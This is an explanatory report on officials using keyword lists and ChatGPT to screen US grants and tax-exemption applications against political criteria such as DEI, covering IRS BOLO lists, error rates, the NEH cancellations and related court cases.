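# Language Models as Classifiers for Enforcing Political Criteria in Public Administration

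## Political criteria, classifiers and the errors they make

In the spring of 2025 an official of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Donald Trump's cost-cutting office, asked ChatGPT whether a federal grant for restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, related to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The output was yes, with the explanation that the project preserved and celebrated Dutch colonial architecture and culture. DOGE cancelled the grant.

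It was one of more than 1,400 grants that DOGE cancelled that April at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations were unlawful.

DOGE was enforcing a political criterion by classification. A criterion is the rule or category that officials say they are enforcing. It is political here because it comes from a government's programme and singles out ideas or causes that the government does not want to support, such as "DEI", "gender ideology" or "environmental justice". A classifier is any procedure, human or software, that assigns an item to a category. Officials enforce a criterion by classification when they put every grant, course, book or document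 through a classifier and attach a consequence to the result. In a growing number of cases the classifier is a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to a request.

Officials have practical reasons to use language models for this work. Beth Simone Noveck (2026) puts the money that Congress directs into grants at more than $1 trillion a year. When Trump gave agencies sixty days to review spending on that scale in January 2025, he probably asked for more reading than their staff could do. Speed also helps officials overcome staff reluctance. Nate Cavanaugh, one of the two DOGE officials at the NEH, testified that DOGE moved fast so that civil servants could not drag their feet. Officials can also use a single prompt to apply the same question to every item, whereas forty reviewers might each interpret it differently.

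There is also a democratic argument that staff who dislike an elected president's priorities should not be able to weaken them by working slowly. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit accepted part of this argument in February 2026, when Chief Judge Albert Diaz (2026) wrote in *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump* that a president may set policy priorities and have subordinates make funding decisions accordingly. But voters also elect Congress, which had written into the NEH's founding statute that the agency should support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities. McMahon gave that provision a good deal of weight.

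### From directive to decision

Cancelling grants on political criteria starts with a directive, such as a statute or an executive order (a president's written instruction to federal agencies), that names the category of grants to cancel. Somebody then has to produce a working definition for sorting the grants, which may be a page of guidance with examples, a list of words, or a question typed into a chatbot. When a language model does the classifying, the written instruction it receives, or prompt, is the working definition. The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open based on its training.

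Next, officials choose which text to examine, a choice that gets too little attention. A grant's records include an application, reviewers' comments, a budget and a short summary. Even a good classifier, given only the summary, cannot recover information that the summary omits. The two DOGE officials used the summaries in a spreadsheet and did not open the applications or look at project websites.

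The classifier assigns the text a label. A label that counts against the item is called a flag, and it means the item may fall in the category. Flags can be yes-or-no or graded. The NEH's own staff, for example, had earlier rated each grant high, medium, low or not applicable. Graded ratings like these leave someone else to decide where to set the cutoff.

Human review should come between the flag and the decision. A reviewer may read the whole file, read only the flag and its one-line explanation, or simply approve the list. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough, which psychologists call automation bias. In the NEH lawsuit, the government could not name one grant that DOGE had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's answer.

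The decision is a separate legal act, and the official who signs it may give a different reason from the one behind the flag. The letters to NEH grantees cited the agency's changed priorities and did not mention DEI. Grantees see only this final decision.

### An official, a word list and a prompt

The NEH's grants met three kinds of classifier in early 2025, so they make a convenient comparison.

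A trained official knows the statute, can read the whole file, and can call the applicant. The official can justify a decision by tying a passage in the application to a clause in the rule, and a superior or a court can question the official about that reasoning. This is slow and expensive. Officials may also disagree with each other, or with judgments they made a month earlier.

A keyword search checks only whether a text contains certain strings of letters. Justin Fox, the other DOGE official, drew up a list that included "tribal", "melting pot", "citizenship" and "equality". The only reason for a match is that the word appears, so "citizenship" counts as much in a study of Roman law as in a campaign leaflet. But anyone with the list can rerun the search, get the same result and argue about a single entry.

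A prompted language model processes the whole passage that the user pastes in, so in principle it can distinguish a study of a slogan from a text that repeats the slogan. It also gives a reason for its label in fluent prose, but it generates that reason in the same way as the rest of its output, and nothing guarantees that the reason describes what produced the label. The Albany explanation is that the project celebrates a culture, but it does not connect this to diversity, equity or inclusion. Fox testified that he gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI and did not know how it interpreted the term, so nobody could check the answer against a rule. He was using ChatGPT to look for more candidates among the grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable", so each yes among them contradicted a trained reader's judgment.

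### Counting errors

To say how often a classifier is wrong, one needs something to score it against. Suppose an agency has 100 grants. Trained readers go through all of them and decide that 20 meet the criterion and 80 do not. Their judgments are the reference labels. Software then flags 25 of the 100. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Meets the criterion | Does not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
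| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 10 grants that the software flagged although they do not meet the criterion are false positives. The 5 that meet it and escaped are false negatives. Four rates follow:

- Prevalence is the share of all items that really meet the criterion: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really meet it: 15 of 25, or 60%.
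- Recall is the share of items meeting it that the software flagged: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of items not meeting it that the software correctly left alone: 70 of 80, or 87.5%.

The software got 85 of the 100 labels right, but it would have got 80 right by flagging nothing. One can therefore learn little about a classifier of this kind from a single accuracy figure.

Low precision is the main risk for grantees, while officials who worry about missing programmes care about recall. Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. If officials loosen the question from "does this promote X?" to "does this relate at all to X?", the software will catch more of the real cases but also flag more items that don't meet the criterion. Precision also drops when few items meet the criterion, even if the software itself performs no worse.

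All of these figures depend on the reference labels. Suppose a second team of readers interprets the criterion more broadly and decides that 8 of the 10 false positives meet it after all. Precision rises from 60% to 92%, since 23 of the 25 flags are now correct, and specificity rises to 97%, although the classifier's answers are unchanged. When readers disagree about what the category covers, the error rates mostly reflect which reading the agency adopted rather than how well the classifier performs.

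### What the two orders define

Most of the US cases stem from two executive orders that Trump signed on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. One defines much more than the other.

Executive Order 14151, *Ending Radical and Wasteful Government DEI Programs and Preferencing* (2025), has no definitions section. In it, Trump told agencies to end, within sixty days and as far as the law allows, all DEI and "environmental justice" offices and positions and all "equity-related" grants or contracts. The order spells out the abbreviations DEI and DEIA (which adds accessibility) but does not define them, and it does not explain "equity-related" or "environmental justice".

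The nearest substitute is the opening section, where Trump described "illegal and immoral discrimination programs" that go by the name of DEI. This can be read narrowly, as covering only programmes that discriminate unlawfully, or broadly, as a judgment that everything under the DEI name is unlawful. The government's lawyers told the Fourth Circuit that some DEI activity is "absolutely" legal, which favours the narrow reading. However, the clause on grants omits the word "illegal" and uses the very broad term "equity-related".

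Trump also told agencies to find discriminatory programmes "under whatever name they appear" and to report whether anyone had relabelled them to keep them going. He was worried about false negatives, but his instruction makes the missing definition more of a problem. Officials who may not rely on a programme's name have to judge its substance, and the order gives no test for that.

Executive Order 14168, *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth* (Federal Register, 2025), has a section defining "sex", "women", "men", "female", "male", "gender ideology" and "gender identity". It defines a female, for example, as a person who belongs at conception to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell. It defines "gender ideology" as replacing biological sex with self-assessed gender identity, allowing what it calls the "false claim" that males can become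 women and vice versa, and requiring all institutions to treat that claim as true.

Much of the order is easy to apply. Agency forms must offer male or female and may not ask for gender identity, which a clerk could check in seconds. It is harder to decide which messages agencies must remove because they "promote or otherwise inculcate" gender ideology, or which grants promote it, because the order defines neither "promote" nor "inculcate". A strict reader would say that a biography of a transgender painter does not promote gender ideology, because it does not require institutions to believe anything, while a loose reader would say that it does if it treats the painter with sympathy.

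The order also lists guidance documents for agencies to withdraw, which are the closest thing in either order to worked examples. Most have titles about transgender students or gender identity. However, one is *Education in a Pandemic*, on the disparate effects of Covid-19 on American students, and nothing in its title suggests the category.

Trump described DEI in more detail in later orders, but differently each time. Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), lists what DEI "includes" in the context of AI, from distorting facts about race or sex to incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Order 14398, *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (March 2026), defines "racially discriminatory DEI activities" as disparate treatment by race or ethnicity in hiring, contracting, access to programmes and the use of an organisation's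 resources. Because this second definition concerns conduct, the subject of a book or the history of a building is irrelevant, and two careful readers with the same personnel file would often agree on whether it applied. But it covers only contractors, and it does not define the "equity-related" grants of January 2025.

### Three complaints about a flag

People who object to a flag may mean that the classifier misapplied a clear definition, that the definition was too vague for reasonable readers to agree on, or that officials should not have used the criterion at all. Each objection calls for a different remedy.

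Misapplication is the simplest kind of error. If software flags a form for asking about gender identity when it asks only for male or female, supporters and opponents of the rule can both see that the software is wrong. The agency should correct the flag and fix or replace the classifier. Error rates are the right evidence for this kind of error because everyone accepts the reference labels.

Errors are harder to identify when the criterion is vague. ChatGPT flagged a project to digitise mid-twentieth-century African American newspapers from California as DEI, saying that it preserved underrepresented voices. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, testified that he did not think the project implicated DEI. Order 14151 contains no rule for deciding which answer was wrong. Neither a better model nor more human review would resolve the disagreement, because someone with authority has to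 define DEI.

The plaintiffs in the Fourth Circuit case made this complaint about "equity-related" and lost. Diaz reasoned that Trump had addressed the clause to his own subordinates and had regulated no private person. He also relied on a 1998 Supreme Court decision about arts grants, which tolerated opaque funding standards because the government was acting as a patron, not punishing anyone. A grantee can still sue over a particular cancellation. The ruling settles a constitutional question, but a phrase precise enough for a court may still be too loose for two readers to sort the same hundred grants in the same way.

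By McMahon's reasoning, DOGE's grant cancellations would have been unlawful even if the classifier had produced no false positives. She thought many of the labels incoherent, including the Albany house's, but held that it was also unlawful to cancel grants whose flags made some sense, such as one for an anthology of Holocaust fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. DOGE had picked out projects for the ideas it believed they expressed. This is what the law calls viewpoint discrimination, government disfavour of speech because of the opinion it expresses.

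Critics often fail to separate objections to the criterion from objections to the classifier's errors. Noveck, for example, cites two flagged grants together, one for a documentary on Jewish women in forced labour during the Holocaust and one for a 40-volume scholarly series on the history of American music. Flagging the music series looks like a clear mistake. The documentary touches on women and a persecuted minority, so on a broad reading of DEI the flag is correct, and the objection must be to the criterion. Noveck does not object to the technology itself, and she recommends a language-model tool that helps towns find and apply for federal grants.

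The two courts also come closest to disagreeing on whether the criterion was lawful. Diaz treated equity as a priority that a president may drop, while McMahon treated DEI as a viewpoint that the government may not punish. But the plaintiffs before Diaz had challenged only the wording of the cancellation clause, and only for vagueness, whereas McMahon had the spreadsheets and testimony in front of her. Diaz was uneasy about what such a record might contain, and wrote in a separate concurrence that the evidence suggested "important programs terminated by keyword".

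## Keyword screening before language models: tax exemptions and research grants

US officials sorted applicants by politically loaded words well before they could use chatbots for the task. The best-documented case began in early 2010 at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, when staff in Cincinnati started pulling out tax-exemption applications from groups with names like "Tea Party". Auditors later read each file, so this is one of the few such programmes with an error count.

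The IRS had a legitimate reason to ask whether groups applying for tax exemption planned to campaign in elections. A charity exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may not take part in election campaigns. A social welfare organisation, exempt under section 501(c)(4), may campaign for or against candidates as long as campaigning is not its main activity. Lobbying for a law, or teaching people about the national debt, does not count as campaigning. But the tax regulations do not say how to measure a main activity, so IRS staff had to judge each group's plans from what it wrote in its application.

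### The "be on the lookout" lists

Around 1 March 2010, a manager in the Determinations Unit, the IRS office in Cincinnati that handles applications for tax-exempt status, asked a specialist to search for Tea Party and similar groups. The Tea Party was a conservative movement, then about a year old, against taxes and government spending. TIGTA (2013), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, reconstructed what followed from emails and interviews. The specialist searched for "Tea Party", "Patriots", "9/12" and other political-sounding names such as "We the People" and "Take Back the Country". In August 2010 the unit issued its first "Be On the Look Out" (BOLO) list, a spreadsheet of things for screeners to watch for. Matching applications went to a team of specialists that had only one member until December 2011.

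The wording kept changing:

| Date | What screeners looked for |
|---|---|
| March–April 2010 | "Tea Party", "Patriots", "9/12" and other political-sounding names |
| August 2010 | Local organisations in the Tea Party movement |
| June 2011 (in practice) | Those three names anywhere in the file; government spending, debt or taxes as an issue; advocacy to "make America a better place to live"; criticism of how the country is run |
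| July 2011 | Organisations involved in politics, lobbying or advocacy |
| January 2012 | Political groups concerned with limiting or expanding government, teaching the Constitution, or social and economic reform |
| May 2012 | Signs of significant political campaign intervention |

Staff compiled the June 2011 wording from several specialists' answers after their superiors asked how the unit was selecting cases. It was never on the BOLO list, and it records what screeners were doing, not what anybody had approved. Lois Lerner, the director of exempt organisations, saw it at a briefing that month and ordered a change. The specialists thought the July replacement was too broad, understandably, since many non-profit groups do some advocacy. They rewrote it in January 2012 without executive approval, and senior managers noticed about three months later. Only the last version, from May 2012,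 names the conduct that the law restricts.

### What was in the held files

By 31 May 2012 the team held 298 applications. The auditors read them all and found no sign of significant campaigning in 91 of the 296 that had complete paperwork. If the auditors' judgments are used as the reference labels, precision was 69%.

IRS officials disagreed with the auditors, saying that applicants often describe their plans vaguely or misunderstand what counts as campaigning, and that experienced staff can recognise a likely campaigner from a description that looks innocent. This is a reasonable point, and the auditors conceded that specialists had sometimes learned of campaigning only after an application came in. But staff had not recorded in the files why they selected each application, so the officials could not show which of the 91 applications staff had selected from experience and which they had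 selected because of the words used.

To look for cases that the screen had missed, the auditors also sampled 501(c)(4) applications that the unit had not sent to the team. They found signs of significant campaigning in 2 of 94 files from one set and 14 of 237 from another. Scaled up, that is about 44 and 141 missed applications, with wide margins of error (8 to 134 and 84 to 198). The team had caught at most 205 real cases, some of them charities rather than 501(c)(4) groups. On the central estimates, the screen's recall for 501(c)(4) groups was about half at best.

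None of the 16 missed files in the samples came from a group with "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in its name, and the auditors concluded that every 501(c)(4) application with one of those names had gone to the team. A campaigning group with such a name was therefore certain to be scrutinized, while one with a neutral name had a good chance of avoiding scrutiny.

Groups with one of the three names made up about a third of the held files, or roughly 100, and 17 of them showed no sign of campaigning, compared with 74 of the other 200 or so. An IRS official could therefore have defended the names as good predictors, at least relative to whatever else the screeners were using. The auditors' objection did not depend on accuracy. They thought that screeners should look for activities, because the tax law is about activities, and that picking groups by name or policy position made the IRS look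 partial even when the guess was right.

The main effect of a flag was delay. By 17 December 2012 the IRS had approved 108 of the 296 applications and denied none, and 28 applicants had withdrawn. The other 160 applications had been open for between 206 and 1,138 days. Their average was 574 days, compared with 238 for ordinary applications that needed extra information. From October 2010 to November 2011, nobody in Cincinnati worked on the cases because the specialist was waiting for guidance from Washington, although the programme manager thought the work was going ahead.

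The letters finally went out in early 2012. Of 170 organisations that received requests for further information, 98 were asked at least one question that the IRS later judged unnecessary, such as one about their officers' political affiliation or their positions on issues. The IRS asked 27 of them for donors' names, and later decided to destroy the donor lists that it should not have requested.

Joseph Grant, the acting commissioner responsible for exempt organisations, defended grouping these applications for review. He said that politically active applicants had increased in number from 2010, and that it made sense to assign similar cases to the same trained staff, as the IRS had done with credit counselling organisations. He also said that approving an application did not show that the closer review had been unnecessary, since many groups had supplied too little information at first. But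 he accepted that selecting by name was inappropriate, and attributed it to career staff who wanted to be efficient and had no partisan motive. The staff said they used "Tea Party" as shorthand for all potentially political cases.

Some evidence supports the shorthand explanation. About two-thirds of the held applications had none of the three names, and even the first batches in 2010 included groups without "Tea Party" in their names. The officials the auditors questioned also said that nobody outside the IRS had influenced the criteria. The claim about numbers is weaker. Total 501(c)(4) applications were slightly lower in the 2010 fiscal year (1,735) than in 2009 (1,751) and rose only afterwards, when the searches had already begun. However, Grant was talking about political applicants in particular, and there is no separate count of those. In any case, screeners given a shorthand will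 search for it, and they caught every application with one of the three names, which suggests that they did.

### "Progressive", "Occupy" and the settlement

After the 2013 audit, members of Congress asked about other words on the lists, including some associated with the left. TIGTA's *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017) covers 17 of the 259 criteria that the IRS may have used between 2004 and 2013. Most of the 259 concerned fraud, abuse or links to terrorism rather than politics. The 17 included "Progressive", "Occupy" (after the 2011 protests against Wall Street), "Green Energy", "Medical Marijuana", "Border Patrol", "We the People" and "ACORN Successors", a label for new groups formed by local chapters of a disbanded community-organising network.

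The auditors had far worse records to work from this time. The IRS had kept a list of the selected cases for only one of the 17 criteria, so they had to search its case system for the words themselves and request 927 files. They ended up with 146 applications that showed political activity and that the IRS had processed because of a criterion or while it was in use. They could confirm the connection in only 83. Processing times for the larger groups, and for "Occupy", were as follows:

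| Criterion | Cases | Under 1 year | 1–2 years | Over 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 61 | 53 | 7 | 1 |
| Healthcare Legislation | 16 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| ACORN Successors | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Medical Marijuana | 12 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| We the People | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Occupy | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Left-leaning groups were also on the lists, and some waited just as long. All five "Occupy" applicants waited more than a year. Most of the "Progressive" applicants did not, though their cases may date back as far as 2004, and the auditors could not say how many had been selected because of that word.

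An internal IRS review of July 2012, which relied only on groups' names, classified about three-quarters of the 199 advocacy cases under 501(c)(4) in the main batch as conservative and fewer than 10 as liberal. The Senate Finance Committee's bipartisan 2015 report also found that most of the held groups were conservative, but that the IRS had flagged and delayed some on the left. Neither finding proves bias by itself, because most new political groups in those years may have been conservative, in which case a neutral screen would also have held mostly conservative groups. The missed cases are better evidence of unequal treatment.

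The IRS scrapped the BOLO lists in June 2013, carried out all nine of the auditors' recommendations, and stopped screening applications as a separate step in October 2014. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation in October 2015 without bringing charges, having found mismanagement but no criminal intent. Two years later the government settled two lawsuits by conservative groups. In one the IRS apologised, and in the other the government agreed to pay $3.5 million to a class of more than 400 organisations.

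### The Senate's list of science grants

The IRS staff had used keywords to choose which files to read closely, while a Senate committee's staff used them to make a public accusation about research funding. In October 2024, Republican staff working for Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a report on the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at US universities. They had searched 32,198 grants with start dates between January 2021 and April 2024 for language associated with DEI, and counted 3,483 of them, worth about $2.05 billion, as promoting DEI or what they called neo-Marxist ideas. In February 2025 Cruz, by then the committee's chairman, published the list of these grants as a spreadsheet.

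Outsiders could now look up any grant on it. Agnel Philip and Lisa Song did so that month for the investigative newsroom ProPublica, in *A Study of Mint Plants. A Device to Stop Bleeding*. The mint grant provided $470,000 to study how the plants had evolved and spread across continents. As far as the reporters could tell, the words that flagged it were "diversify", which referred to plants, and "female", in a passage about supporting a young woman scientist on the team. The summary of the bleeding device mentioned "victims", meaning people with gunshot wounds, and "trauma", meaning the wounds.

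These mistakes are of two kinds. The keyword search matched "diversify", "victims" and "trauma" where they were used in an unrelated sense. It matched "female" in its ordinary sense, in a project that researched mint but did offer something to a woman scientist.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated how common such mistakes were by reading 100 grants chosen at random from the spreadsheet. Alexander judged that about 40 deserved the label "woke", about 40 did not, and about 20 were borderline. That puts precision between 40% and 60%, depending on how one counts the borderline cases. The estimate rests on one reader's judgment, and a sample of 100 has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, but even 60% is below the IRS figure.

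Many of the grants that Alexander cleared were for ordinary science, with a sentence or two about outreach to under-represented groups. Scientists had reason to include these sentences, because the NSF scores proposals on their "broader impacts" as well as their scientific merit, and Congress has listed the participation of women and minorities in science among the goals that count. Cruz's staff could fairly reply that this was their complaint, since an agency that gets physicists to write about diversity has made diversity part of the grant. On that view, the physics grant was correctly flagged and the NSF's rules are to blame. But the $2.05 billion would then not be a measure of spending on DEI, because nearly all the money in such a grant pays for the physics.

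### The agencies' own lists

Agencies drew up their own lists after President Trump's orders of January 2025. In early February *The Washington Post* reported that NSF staff were checking active grants against a list of words that included "women", "female", "trauma", "barrier", "biased" and "institutional", and sending any matches for further review. Several of these are common technical terms that are hard to avoid, as in "energy barrier" in chemistry and "biased estimator" in statistics. By March *The New York Times* had collected nearly 200 terms from documents at various agencies. Some of the documents listed words for staff to avoid in the government's own writing, while others listed words for flagging grant proposals for review.

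The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most federal medical research, had something closer to a grading scheme. According to guidance that *Nature* reported in March 2025, NIH staff were to sort projects into four groups: those whose sole purpose was related to DEI, those that partly supported DEI activities, those that only contained DEI-related language, and those with no connection to it. NIH could refuse to fund the first group and ask the next two to drop an activity or reword a passage. This is much better than matching words alone, because staff must judge how much of the project the flagged words describe. A reader who followed the guidance would not have put the mint study at risk.

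It still left DEI undefined, which mattered most in medical research. Waldman (2025) reported in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* that the mass cancellations at NIH included research into why women and sexual, racial or ethnic minorities may be more at risk of certain diseases. The group is the subject of such a study, so the keywords describe the whole project in their ordinary sense. Whether the study counts as DEI depends on whether the category covers research about a group or only advocacy for one, which cannot be determined from a list of words.

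### What the agencies admitted in Thakur v. Trump

For most of 2025 it was hard for outsiders to prove which grants agencies had cancelled because of a keyword. The cancellation letters gave standard reasons, and the agencies did not explain their searches to grant recipients. A lawsuit by University of California (UC) researchers eventually produced some answers.

Researchers filed *Thakur v. Trump* in June 2025 on behalf of colleagues across the UC system, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history. The lead plaintiff is Neeta Thakur, a physician at UC San Francisco. The first court order to restore grants covered the NSF, the NEH and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). By September, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) was also dealing with the Defense Department, the Transportation Department and NIH, which had cut funding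 in bulk through similar form letters.

In July 2026 the agencies signed stipulations, statements of fact that both sides accept, so that the case could go ahead without discovery (the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents and testimony). They admitted screening grants with keywords related to diversity, gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *White House Admits It Used Keywords* (2026), reprinted from the news site CalMatters. They also accepted that they had not ended any grant for a breach of its terms by the researchers. The agencies had used "general criteria, rather than grant-specific assessment", in words that the researchers' lawyers quoted to the court.

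Chambers' *UC researcher plaintiffs file for class certification and summary judgment*, a summary that seems to come from the researchers' side, lists the admissions by agency. The NEH, NSF, NIH and the Defense and Transportation departments admitted that they had chosen grants which "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration". The EPA had by then reached a settlement in principle.

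The word "presumed" matters because a keyword search can show that a summary contains the phrase "vaccine hesitancy" but not what the researcher thinks about vaccines. A project with that phrase in its title may well aim to persuade more people to get vaccinated. To determine the researcher's viewpoint, an official has to read the project or assume the answer. The agencies agreed that they had made no grant-specific assessment, so they could only assume.

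Chambers reports that the Energy Department, by contrast, admitted ending 283 grants in states that voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and sparing 340 in states that voted for Trump, "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives 284, which, added to the 340, matches its starting total of 624 grants that no longer fit the administration's priorities. The government's lawyers said that staff had spent months individually reviewing more than 2,000 grants to arrive at the 624, and had then ended the 284 for "rational political reasons". Sorting by state uses no keywords, is easy to check and involves practically no error, so any objection has to be to the criterion itself.

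The government's general defence is that none of this required an assessment of individual grants. Its lawyers argue that the president has the power to set priorities, which the Fourth Circuit had accepted, and that federal rules let an agency end a grant that no longer serves those priorities if the terms of the award allow it. On this view, researchers know from those terms that this can happen, and ending a grant on these grounds doesn't accuse anyone of bad work. If that is right, keyword screening seems easier to defend here than it was at the IRS. An agency that no longer wants to fund work on vaccine hesitancy, whatever its conclusions, only needs to find the grants on that topic, and a search for the phrase will do that fairly well.

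The agencies, however, accepted a different description, about viewpoints, and many of the words on the 2025 lists are poor guides even to topic. "Barrier" and "female" appear in summaries on almost any subject. The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026) still lists the use of keyword searches as disputed, because the government says it ended grants that no longer fitted its priorities. The two accounts are compatible, since priorities were the reason for the cancellations and a keyword search was a way of finding grants to cancel. Little about the method was left to dispute after July 2026, and in November the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal over the first court order.

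### How much money was involved

Press reports on the UC grants give totals that differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because they count different things.

The largest figure, more than 1,000 grants worth nearly $2 billion, comes from the researchers' lawyers, according to Lost Coast Outpost, and appears to cover everything in the lawsuit. *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports roughly $1 billion in grants that the lower courts ordered the government to restore. The smallest figure, $150 million, is from the Daily Bruin's *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration’s appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (2026) and refers to the ruling that the government asked the Supreme Court to review. That appeal concerned only the first order, which covered the NSF, the NEH and the EPA, and the EPA's part dropped out with the settlement.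 The NIH, a much larger funder of a university system with several medical schools, came under a later order.

The largest total also includes grants that were not cancelled through keyword screening, although headlines tend to present it as a total for screening. The Energy Department chose its grants by state. In the summer of 2025 the NSF suspended hundreds of grants at UCLA, and NIH and its parent department ended about 500 in the UC system, because the administration accused UCLA of illegal affirmative action, of tolerating antisemitism and of letting transgender women compete in women's sport. When researchers challenged the NSF's suspensions, the government's lawyers argued that these had nothing to do with the keyword-based cancellation of "equity-related" grants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary. The $150 million is probably the best of the three figures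 for grants cancelled over their language, but it is too low because it leaves out the Defense and Transportation departments and NIH, which also admitted to screening.

### What a word list can be relied on to do

The people who compile a keyword list can predict, before running it, most of the matches that will use a word in the wrong sense. "Trauma" will match text about surgery, and "diversify" will match text about botany and investment. The compilers can remove a word, or require it to appear next to another one, and see at once how many matches disappear. These corrections take little effort, but each one makes the list miss some cases it was meant to find.

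Editing a keyword list does not help it distinguish discussion of a topic from advocacy, because both use the same words. A study of why Black patients have worse outcomes and a campaign for racial preferences in hiring might share half their vocabulary. The IRS had the same problem in 2011, when "government debt" was among the issues its screeners looked for. The phrase fits a group that teaches people about the budget as well as one that wants to unseat a senator, but tax law treats the two quite differently.

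An advantage of keyword lists is that outsiders can check them if they get to see them. Philip and Song and Alexander found the faults in the Senate spreadsheet within weeks of its release, using only public grant summaries. In the UC case, the agencies had not explained their searches, and researchers had to litigate for 13 months to get an admission that keywords had played any part. The admission came in an agreed statement of facts, and outsiders would still need the agencies' internal records to count wrong matches.

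A list of search terms is not enough to establish why a particular application was held back. When TIGTA reran the old IRS terms for its 2017 audit, it could identify applicants with "Progressive" in their names, but not which of them a screener had held back for that reason. That would require a record, made at the time, of which term matched which file. TIGTA had made a similar recommendation in 2013, that the IRS record why it chose each application for closer review. The IRS agreed only to look into whether it could do this without slowing down its work. TIGTA replied that a brief explanation was unlikely to make much difference to cases that had been open for an average of 574 days.

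## ChatGPT and the humanities grants

DOGE kept the kind of record that TIGTA's auditors had wanted from the IRS. Its spreadsheet of NEH grants had a "DEI Rationale" column that gave a reason for each flag, in most cases a sentence written by ChatGPT. The spreadsheet became public in March 2026 through the lawsuit over the cancellations. The American Council of Learned Societies (2026), a federation of scholarly organisations and the lead plaintiff, put 39 exhibits online, including Fox's working files and the sworn testimony of four officials. These exhibits, which McMahon also relied on, show the review almost step by step.

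### Ratings by the NEH's own staff

The NEH began its own review before DOGE arrived. On 7 February 2025 Brett Bobley, the agency's chief information officer, told staff to check grants made since January 2021, when Joe Biden became president, and identify any that promoted DEI, "environmental justice" or "gender ideology". The directors of the programme offices rated each grant high, medium, low or N/A in each category and added comments. McDonald, the acting chairman, testified that the purpose was to find grants for possible cancellation.

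These readers knew the field, but they applied the categories broadly. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) quotes some of their comments. The readers rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers in the Midwest "high" because it discussed racial discrimination, the taking of Indigenous land and environmental justice. They rated a study by Nicole Jenkins, one of the plaintiffs, "medium" because it discussed white supremacy and discrimination against Black women. Bobley had asked what the grants promoted, but in these comments the readers described what the grants discussed. A grant to the American Historical Association received a "high" for environmental justice because, in McDonald's words, it "violated the administration's views" on climate change.

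Even on this broad reading, staff rated 1,162 grants N/A, roughly three-quarters of those under review. Their ratings are the closest thing to reference labels in this case, although the staff were working under orders and knew what the ratings were for.

### Fox's detection list

Fox and Cavanaugh first met McDonald and Adam Wolfson, who ran the NEH's grant programmes, on 12 March. Before the meeting, Fox had downloaded the NEH's grants from the public website grants.gov and searched their descriptions for the words on a "Detection List". Besides the words already mentioned, the list included "immigrants", "refugees", "solidarity" and "gay". It did not include "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual", which Fox said he could just as well have added. He sorted the matches under two headings, "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". One of the "craziest" was for a virtual-reality tour of ancient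 Native American sites at Mesa Verde and Wupatki, with Native American guides.

In *Video-Recorded Deposition of Justin Fox* (2026), Fox played down the list. He said that it was preparation for the first meeting, that he never showed it to McDonald, and that it "got thrown out" once Wolfson sent a better spreadsheet from the NEH's own database. This is plausible, because the later files do use the NEH's data. However, McMahon counted keyword searches among DOGE's methods of selecting grants, and Fox and Cavanaugh drafted a DOGE post on X about cancelled grants, published on 20 May, that included four of the 25 "craziest" grants. Fox explained that they had since read the full descriptions, and that these grants still conflicted most clearly with the president's orders.

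On the day of that first meeting, Cavanaugh also emailed McDonald a list of 1,295 grants under the title "Biden Grants". The grants had about $322 million left to spend, which, according to the spreadsheet, "can presumably be clawed back". McDonald understood the aim to be a "clean slate". DOGE had not yet received the staff ratings, and Fox had not yet run any of the N/A grants through ChatGPT.

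### The prompt, phrase by phrase

Wolfson sent the staff ratings on Thursday 13 March, and Fox and Cavanaugh spent the weekend on them. They marked every grant that staff had rated high, medium or low as a DEI "yes", so a passing connection now counted as much as a central one. Fox then ran the descriptions of the N/A grants through an OpenAI model inside Excel. He testified that nobody had told him to use a language model. He gave the model the same instruction each time, followed by the grant's description.

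The instruction begins with a question about whether the text relates "at all to DEI". In Executive Order 14151, Trump had told agencies to list organisations that received money "to provide or advance" DEI, which concerns the purpose of the money. A project only has to touch on the subject to "relate" to DEI, and the words "at all" remove any minimum. A model that follows this instruction should answer yes for a book that mentions racial discrimination on one page. Fox therefore favoured recall over precision. He could reply that the same order also contains the phrase "equity-related", which is nearly as loose, and that he only wanted candidates for other people to examine. That would be a reasonable first pass, as long as someone with time and authority then reviewed the candidates.

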